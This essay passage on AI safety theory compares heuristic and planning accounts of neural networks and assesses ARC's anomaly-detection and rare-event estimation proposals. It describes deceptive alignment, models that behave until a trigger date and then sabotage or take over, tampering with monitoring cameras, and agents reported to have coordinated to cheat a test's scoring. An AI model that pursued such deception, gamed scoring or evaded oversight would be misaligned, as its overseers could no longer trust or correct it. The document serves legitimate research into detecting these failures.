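The assumption that rules fire independently is unrealistic. Rules for French grammar often fire together, so tests cover their combinations many times, while a rule for French grammar and one for chemical safety may fire together much less often than the calculation assumes. The inputs that matter may also differ from those in the tests, because someone may put the system to a new use or deliberately look for inputs that trigger unrelated rules together. People can construct strange strings that make a language model output almost any text they want. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* suggests that this works because the string activates an odd set of heuristics whose effects combine.

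### Simple rules that carry out a plan

So far, the rules have combined by accident. They can also combine to plan. Imagine a robot in a maze made of squares, with the number 0 on the exit. Two rules are enough to get it out:

1. In each round, every unnumbered square next to a square numbered *n* gets the number *n* + 1.
2. Once the robot's own square has a number, the robot keeps moving to a neighbouring square with a lower one.

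If the robot's square gets the number 12, the robot reaches the exit in 12 moves, and no shorter route exists. If someone moves the exit or blocks a corridor and the numbering starts again, the same rules find the best new route. The networks trained on Manhattan taxi directions, by contrast, failed on detours. Each rule is simple and local enough to count as a heuristic, and neither refers to a route, but together they search the maze for the best way to reach a goal.

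A transformer would need a layer, or a written-out step, for each round of numbering. This limits how far it could look ahead this way but doesn't rule out planning. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* says that any kind of high-level behaviour could emerge from heuristics, and counts this as a weakness of the hypothesis, which is then consistent with every forecast of how future systems will behave.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the standard account of how planning could become dangerous, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. They contrast learned optimisers with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics",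 which they thought training was more likely to produce in many models of the time. The maze rules fit both descriptions, so finding heuristics in a network isn't enough to show that it's the harmless kind.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a rough model of when training would produce a search. Training can do the work in advance, by tuning rules for each kind of situation, or it can build a search that works out what to do on the spot. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. Suppose training can spend *P* bits in total, there are *N* kinds of situation that each need their own rules, and it costs *f*(*x*) bits to build a search that contributes *x* bits whenever the system uses it. Each situation then gets

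(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits.

For example, suppose *P* is 100,000 and a 20-bit search uses 20,000 of it. With 100 kinds of situation, rules alone provide 1,000 bits each, and building the search lowers this to 820. With 10,000 kinds of situation, rules alone provide only 10 bits each, and the search raises this to 28. The model therefore predicts more searching in more varied environments. It probably overstates this effect, because it assumes that no two kinds of situation can share a rule, and a bag of heuristics handles variety by sharing rules.

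Searching is also not the same as steadily pursuing an aim. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Belrose and Pope have an example that bears on the second half of this. A hospital's planning system generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never perform the surgery, because that plan happens to fool the classifier. The system has an objective and searches hard, but it doesn't hack the hospital's computers to avoid lawsuits. (It does fail the patient, so the example is also one of harm without a scheme.)

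Search may not be necessary, either. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might competently head for the red objects. They present the agent as an optimiser with the wrong objective, but in an open room, applying the single rule "move towards anything red" at every step would produce the same seemingly determined behaviour.

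### What scheming would require

Even a system that plans well wouldn't necessarily scheme. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights. It must represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and have some representation of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

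In their toy example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a grid, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this does best by pretending to want A until training can no longer change it.

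Two rules could reproduce this behaviour exactly, one for going to A during training and one for going to B afterwards. But the second rule would never have fired in training, so training couldn't have strengthened it.

Perhaps the best reason to doubt that heuristics will scheme is that learned rules come from situations that occurred in training, and the chance to defect after training isn't one of them. A planner doesn't need a stored rule for that situation, because it works out what to do from its objective. So the disagreement is over whether training produces a lasting objective and rules general enough to plan with.

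The forum post *What should we think about shard theory* accepts that shard theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well, but argues that the theory doesn't rule out their becoming more coherent. It argues that systems will, by default, become more coherent as they become more intelligent and reflect more. A person can notice that their values conflict and adopt a principle to settle the conflict, and a model that reasons about its own behaviour might do something similar.

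### Are real failures scattered?

Accidental combinations of heuristics should cause scattered errors. One might make an agent delete backups, and another might make it send a message to the wrong person. They don't explain a long series of harmful steps that all serve the same end very well. Even if one step in 1,000 went wrong independently, and every error served that end, the chance of 20 in a row would be 10⁻⁶⁰. To keep pursuing an aim, a model needs something that carries over from step to step, such as a rule that keeps firing, a plan in its notes or a search that returns to the same objective.

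Hägele and colleagues measured how scattered the failures of capable models are. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a model writes code that fails 30 of 100 tests on average. If it fails the same 30 every time, the incoherence is zero. If it fails each test at random 30% of the time, bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the incoherence is 0.21/0.30 = 70%.

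The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They answered questions about science and safety, and repaired software. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Longer runs of the same task were also more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the fact that harder tasks take longer doesn't fully account for the trend.

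Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, but an agent often can't undo its actions in the world and try again. The researchers conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

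These results fit the prediction of scattered errors, but the measure compares separate runs, not the steps within a run. A model that picked a different wrong aim in each run and pursued it relentlessly would score as highly incoherent. A model that deliberately sabotaged a random 1% of its runs would too, because its error would be 0.01 and its bias² only 0.0001, making its incoherence 99%.

The study doesn't directly test accidental combinations, either. If two rules together cause an error on a particular input, they will cause the same error every time the network receives exactly that input, and the study would count it as bias. The variation arises because the model picks its words partly at random, so the network soon has a different text to continue in each run. In the multiple-choice tasks, the examples in the prompt also varied.

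Scattered errors are weak evidence about mechanism, as an experiment by Hägele and colleagues shows. They trained transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining errors were increasingly scattered. Yet the networks had learned from a procedure with a single fixed objective. A system can have one aim and pursue it unreliably. The researchers didn't investigate why incoherence grows.

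They also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that bias would come to dominate where training rewards something else, because a more capable model would get better at the wrong thing.

### Failures that point the same way

Some misbehaviour is too consistent to be a series of unrelated accidents. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. On a selection of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. A model trained on similar code didn't do this if the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

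The heuristics picture can accommodate this if the extra training strengthened something that many answers share, rather than causing chance interactions between rules. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* speculates that training on human feedback needs few examples because it mainly changes how existing heuristics combine, and one such change could push many answers in the same direction. The network might instead represent a character or a goal that training on the flawed code made more prominent. We can't distinguish these explanations from the answers alone, because they show a shared tendency across separate questions, none of which required the model to keep to a plan.

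Agents that work for days are a harder test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The report found that OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated for days to trick a test's scoring system into accepting cheats. Independent accidents can't explain that coordination. It looks more like the case that Hägele and colleagues set aside, in which training rewards something other than what people want.

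But a shared aim in the agents' behaviour doesn't show how their networks produced that behaviour. The agents may have searched for ways to raise the score, or rules that favour whatever raises the score may have kept firing, with each agent's messages activating them again in the others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate which "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

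## Would a formal account show whether a model is safe?

Even if someone produced a formal explanation of a large model's low loss, it would cover only one input distribution. Suppose two models are trained on data from days 1 to 40. One always answers honestly, while the other answers honestly until day 50 and then starts to sabotage its users' work. Both have the same training loss, so correct explanations of that loss lead to the same number. These explanations can't show how either model will behave from day 50 on without a premise that connects the training inputs to the later ones.

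ARC's two main proposals add different premises. Mechanistic anomaly detection assumes that a model that behaved well in training will also behave well on a new input if all the reasons for its good behavior still apply. Low probability estimation assumes that we can specify an input distribution broad enough to include the dangerous inputs, and then work out how often the model would do harm on inputs drawn from it.

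### What changes on day 50

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when the network arrives at its output in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks innocent. It doesn't flag an odd input that the network handles as usual. The method doesn't require knowing in advance what a failure looks like, just as a factory can measure its products and discard any that differ a lot from the average without knowing what a faulty one looks like.

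Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, discussed the method with Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP. Filan described a model that makes the same plan every day, to behave well through day 49 and take over on day 50. It then looks up the date and does what the plan prescribes. On day 50 it would follow the same routine as before, so Filan doubted that the takeover would count as a new mechanism.

Xu's answer was that the explanation of the model's earlier behaviour has to mention the date check. Suppose training ends on day 40 and people use the model until day 60. The method then works like this:

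1. Collect training inputs on which the model did no harm.
2. Find an explanation of why it did no harm. The model has a branch that leads to a takeover, so the explanation must include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always passed.
3. On each new input, test whether every statement in the explanation still holds. On day 45 the check passes, so there is no alarm, although the model has never seen that date before.
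4. On day 50 the check fails. The method raises an alarm, and the developers can take the model offline and retrain it.

Nobody has to know what the model would have done after the check failed, but the developers must be sure that it did no hidden harm in training. Otherwise, the explanation will include that harm as normal behavior. The developers also need time to react. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which set out the proposal, notes that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some high-stakes situations.

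The alarm's usefulness depends heavily on how specific the explanation is. If the explanation were that the date was always between day 1 and day 40, the alarm would go off on day 41 for no good reason. If it were only that the model's outputs were always harmless, the alarm would not go off until the model had produced a harmful output that someone could recognise. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding sufficiently specific explanations as the main technical risk, ahead of defining an explanation and checking whether it covers a particular case.

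### Alarms from a table and from a bag of heuristics

If a network were a literal lookup table, the explanation of its training performance would be that every training input had a row. New inputs have no row, so an alarm for inputs the explanation doesn't cover would go off on every one of them. If the network were a compressed store that interpolated between examples, the explanation would be that every training input lay close to a stored example, and the alarm would go off on inputs far from all of them. This has some empirical support, since Bonnasse-Gahot's image classifiers made more errors on images far from any training example.

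Measuring distance alone wouldn't be enough to detect the model that waits for day 50. Inputs from day 49 and day 50 may differ in a single number, and their representations may be almost identical until the layer that performs the check. An explanation in terms of stored examples has to cover how the network measures similarity, because the check could be part of that measurement.

For a bag of heuristics, the explanation must include which rules never fired together in training. For example, the agent that deletes backups when two harmless rules coincide never deleted anything in training, partly because those two rules never fired on the same input. The alarm goes off the first time they do. But in the earlier example of a network with 1,000 rules, about one new input in twelve contained a combination of three rules that had never occurred in a million tests, and nearly all such combinations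 were harmless. If the explanation listed every missing combination, the alarm would go off on every one of those inputs.

We can do better by explaining only why the agent never deleted the backups. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 rules push towards deletion and any two of them are enough to cause it. If each rule fires independently on one input in 1,000, about 120 of the 190 possible pairs will occur somewhere in a million training inputs, where training can correct them. At least one of the other 70 or so will occur on about one new input in 14,000, a tolerable rate of alarms. However, we had to name the deletion of backups as the behaviour to explain, and part of the appeal of mechanistic anomaly detection is that it might catch kinds of harm nobody had thought of.

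### New but harmless

Xu's example of a false alarm is a model trained only on data from before a certain year. On New Year's Day, a fact that had always been true becomes false, just as on day 50. Filan added harder cases, such as a military command responding to its first attempted coup, or someone learning chess for the first time. If a meteor were heading for Earth, deflecting it and using the distraction to start a rebellion would both be unprecedented, but we would want a model to do only the first.

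Xu first considered new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. He argued that the method can treat everything new in them as an anomaly. Anything that happens much more often than once in a million inputs would have appeared in a million training inputs, so false alarms should occur about once in a million inputs. This is correct for any single kind of novelty, but the frequencies of many rare kinds add up, as they do for the combinations of three rules. The argument therefore works only if the explanation treats few things as distinct.

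Inputs from a different distribution are even harder. Xu hopes that a model often handles a new situation with the reasoning it learned in training. A network that uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than before shouldn't raise an alarm, and neither should an AI journalist that reports on a coup the way it reports on everything else. The journalist should raise an alarm if it starts inventing facts. Filan objected that a description of reasoning general enough to cover both familiar tasks and a first game of chess might also cover "wait until you can take over, then do it". Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

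His other reply was to test less. The original proposal imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. People use the predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. The danger is that a plan will tamper with the cameras, so that the diamond appears to be safe after a robber has taken it. In training, the diamond appears on camera because light from a real diamond reaches a working camera. Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for this normal reason, but he doesn't mind why it is still in the vault. If the model has to win a game of chess against the devil to keep it there, that shouldn't cause an alarm. (The diamond stands for people who are alive and well.)

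He sketched a test for a vault that has a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is there in half of the training cases. Both sensors then report a diamond half of the time, rather than the quarter expected if they were unrelated, because the diamond sets off both. Each sensor also malfunctions in, say, one case in 1,000, so both malfunction together in about one case in a million. An explanation that must account for 99.9% of the variation in training has to include the diamond but can leave out these joint malfunctions. If a plan then tampers with each sensor separately, the explanation doesn't account for their agreement, and the method raises an alarm.

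A robber who leaves a glass copy of the right weight is harder to catch. A single object still sets off both sensors, so Xu's simple explanation still applies. The Alignment Research Center suggests that a more detailed explanation would fail here, since the picture normally stays the same from moment to moment only because the diamond's atoms stay in place. But a more detailed explanation also fails more often for innocent reasons, such as a guard picking up the diamond to dust it.

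Researchers can test detectors without settling these questions. In one proposed test, an attacker trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. The detector must determine whether the trigger caused the model's output on a given input. A harder test uses mechanisms that arise naturally. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the right one or because it has represented the character as ignorant.

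Even so, according to ARC's 2026 overview of its research, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author can't explain how the method would work and reports that it is mostly on hold.

### Estimating what is too rare to test

Low probability estimation is easier to state. Given a model *M*, an input distribution and a test *C* that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic, estimate

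*p* = P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1)

when *p* is too small to find by sampling. If 10,000 random runs produce no catastrophe, the true probability could be one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour in a test, we would have to write documents that look as if they come from 2032, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them. It may be easier to construct a distribution of documents, with a random name for the president and random choices for other details we can't predict. Most of these documents would be unconvincing, but a few might have every detail right.

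Hilton then imagines that three neurons each check one detail, and that the weights show that the model would misbehave if all three fired together. Suppose each fires on one document in a million, independently of the others. The probability that all three fire is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸,

so we would need about 10¹⁸ random documents to see it happen once. But 10 million documents are enough to see each neuron fire about ten times. Multiplying the three measured rates gives an estimate that is usually right to within a factor of two or so, without a single example of the bad behaviour. If developers then trained the model to lower this estimate, they could remove the branch without ever having triggered it.

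The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the neurons fire independently. If each of the other two neurons fires 1% of the time when the first one does, the probability that all three fire is 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100 million times higher than if they were independent. If all three always fire together, it is 10⁻⁶. Counting how often each neuron fires doesn't distinguish these cases.

Dependence between conditions often comes from the world rather than the model. The former ARC researcher who criticised its plans in 2025 gives the example of a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and the model's weights needn't contain that information. According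 to him, ARC holds that an estimate only has to use what the model has learned about such connections. He finds this reasonable but doubts that it would help to predict ordinary misbehaviour, because a model doesn't need to learn how often users will send prompts that trigger it.

### Tests on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an ARC paper published at ICLR 2025, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. Their stand-in for a catastrophe was the model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", above all others. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions with independent tokens, including random hexadecimal strings and jumbles of English words.

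To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens whose probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimators were limited to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They use importance sampling: they draw inputs from a different distribution, where the target token is more common, and then correct for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 100 times as likely, each occurrence of it counts as 1/100. One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can account for interactions between tokens.

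Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, follows ARC's idea of assuming independence unless someone has pointed out a reason to doubt it. It splits the network's final representation of each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from each input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 real representations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target token. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

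Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both kinds of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

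The former ARC researcher calls this a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method based on ARC's ideas lost to the baseline, though he adds that first experiments aren't conclusive. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which is practically impossible for some functions. For example, SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

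A later study by Parulekar and Liu, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), used the same models and distributions and makes the ranking less clear. They point out that the loss formula can't handle an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, so some of its lead may have depended on the adjustment.

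Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many representations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the target token. It discards the low scorers, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. On a measure that penalises estimates equally for being too high or too low, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes. Quadratic logit decomposition did better on a measure that penalises underestimates more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

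Both methods handled statistical dependence poorly. According to Parulekar and Liu, the overestimates occurred because uncorrelated parts of a representation can still depend on each other. Their own method assumes that the numbers in an adjusted version of the representation vary independently, and they attribute some large underestimates to a mismatch between the assumed distribution and the real one.

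Neither method could reliably detect a model that becomes dangerous only in 2032, because both extrapolate from the final representations of ordinary inputs. If an earlier layer checks the year and the check never passes in the sample, those representations may contain no trace of the dangerous branch. Hilton says that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. ARC later beat sampling on networks with random weights, but this doesn't show that its methods can find such a check, because those networks haven't learned any.

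The experiments are also far from the intended use, because they concern a single token and a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions. The former ARC researcher doubts that anyone could estimate how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write a story that ends with a threat to kill the user, because it could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that estimates the probability of complete harmful answers by sampling from a version of the model altered to be unsafe, but only for one fixed prompt at a time.

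Even a perfect estimate may be of little use if the distribution gives the dangerous input too little weight. In an example from ARC's discussions, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a certain 617-digit number, which nobody can calculate yet. Any distribution we can write down will produce those factors with negligible probability, so training the model to lower the estimate would hardly affect the model. Hilton suggests defining a distribution indirectly, for example as all the inputs that a function like SHA-256 turns into a long string of zeros, and applying the estimator to it even though nobody can list those inputs. The same approach might work for the prime factors, but someone would have to think of that trigger first.

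### Must an explanation reveal deception?

*Returning to ARC* argues that if we understand mechanistically why a model's predictions are good in training, we can also predict when they will get worse. Its example is a model that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. We could predict that this model will stop telling the truth only if the explanation includes that belief. The former ARC researcher worries that the explanation might include the model's good behaviour only as an empirical regularity, like "Obama" following "Barack", and leave out the reasons for it.

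Explaining the average loss accurately doesn't require finding the reasons, because a check that fails on one input in a billion barely changes the average. An estimator could ignore the check and still be as accurate as sampling a million runs.

Estimating the probability of harm directly doesn't automatically help. If the probability is 10⁻⁹, a million random runs give an expected squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, so it beats sampling even though it uses no information about the model. ARC's conjecture is more demanding, because a single explanation has to work for every computing budget. With a trillion runs, sampling's squared error falls to 10⁻²¹, and zero is no longer good enough. But at that budget the estimator would have enough compute to search for the check, so the explanation might still not mention it.

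ARC's best answer is its newer rule that an explanation may assume facts about the data but has to use those facts to derive everything the network computes. For the model that waits for day 50, the explanation may assume that no training input came from later than day 40, but not that the check always passed, since that isn't a fact about the data. To derive the model's good behaviour, the explanation has to include the part of the network that compares the date with 50, and anyone using the explanation can then work out what happens on day 50.

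This is harder if the model recognises tests by many small signs instead of a date. The relevant fact about the data would then be that the training inputs look like tests, which may be hard to state without describing all those signs. Explanations that refer to goals could also fail to reveal deception. We explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stocking the shelves is their job. The former ARC researcher thinks explanations of AI systems will need steps like this too. But if the whole explanation is that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond, it is true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

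Showing that each part of a network is harmless isn't enough to show that the network is safe. ARC's overview points out that a single neuron can't be deceptive, because deception lies in the way the parts interact. Similarly, heuristics that are harmless individually could be deceptive in combination. ARC therefore wants parts that are simple and can't work together to produce a bad result. The overview adds that someone could in principle scramble a program so thoroughly that its finished code revealed nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Studying a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way, which is one reason ARC wants to build the explanation while the network is training.

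Neither side claims to have settled the matter. *Returning to ARC* gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant. The former researcher's estimate is much lower. In its *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to anyone who wants to understand the objections.

### What a complete table would settle

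Suppose someone proved the lookup-table account for a particular model. We would know the stored content, the measure of similarity and the rule for combining answers, and could calculate the model's training and test loss from them. We would also know which texts the model can reproduce and which of its correct answers are copies.

If the model were a literal table, we could show much more about its safety. A computer can search a table with ten trillion rows, so we could find any row that prescribed sabotage on day 50, provided that we could recognise sabotage. We also wouldn't need a premise about new inputs, because the table couldn't do anything on an input without a row.

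Interpolation removes that guarantee because the model also produces outputs for inputs that match no row, and those outputs depend on its measure of similarity. A learned measure could place all documents that look like tests close to one set of examples and all others close to a different set. Every stored example might be harmless by itself, but an instruction for deleting files that is fine in one setting could be ruinous in another. To find out whether the model is safe, we would have to explain the measure of similarity, which could be as hard as explaining the whole network.

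The account also wouldn't show that the model has no plans. A table could store a plan, one step per row, and a model that writes notes to itself could follow the plan from row to row. If the training data describes people who behave well while watched and differently afterwards, a model that retrieves and blends what it has stored can do the same.
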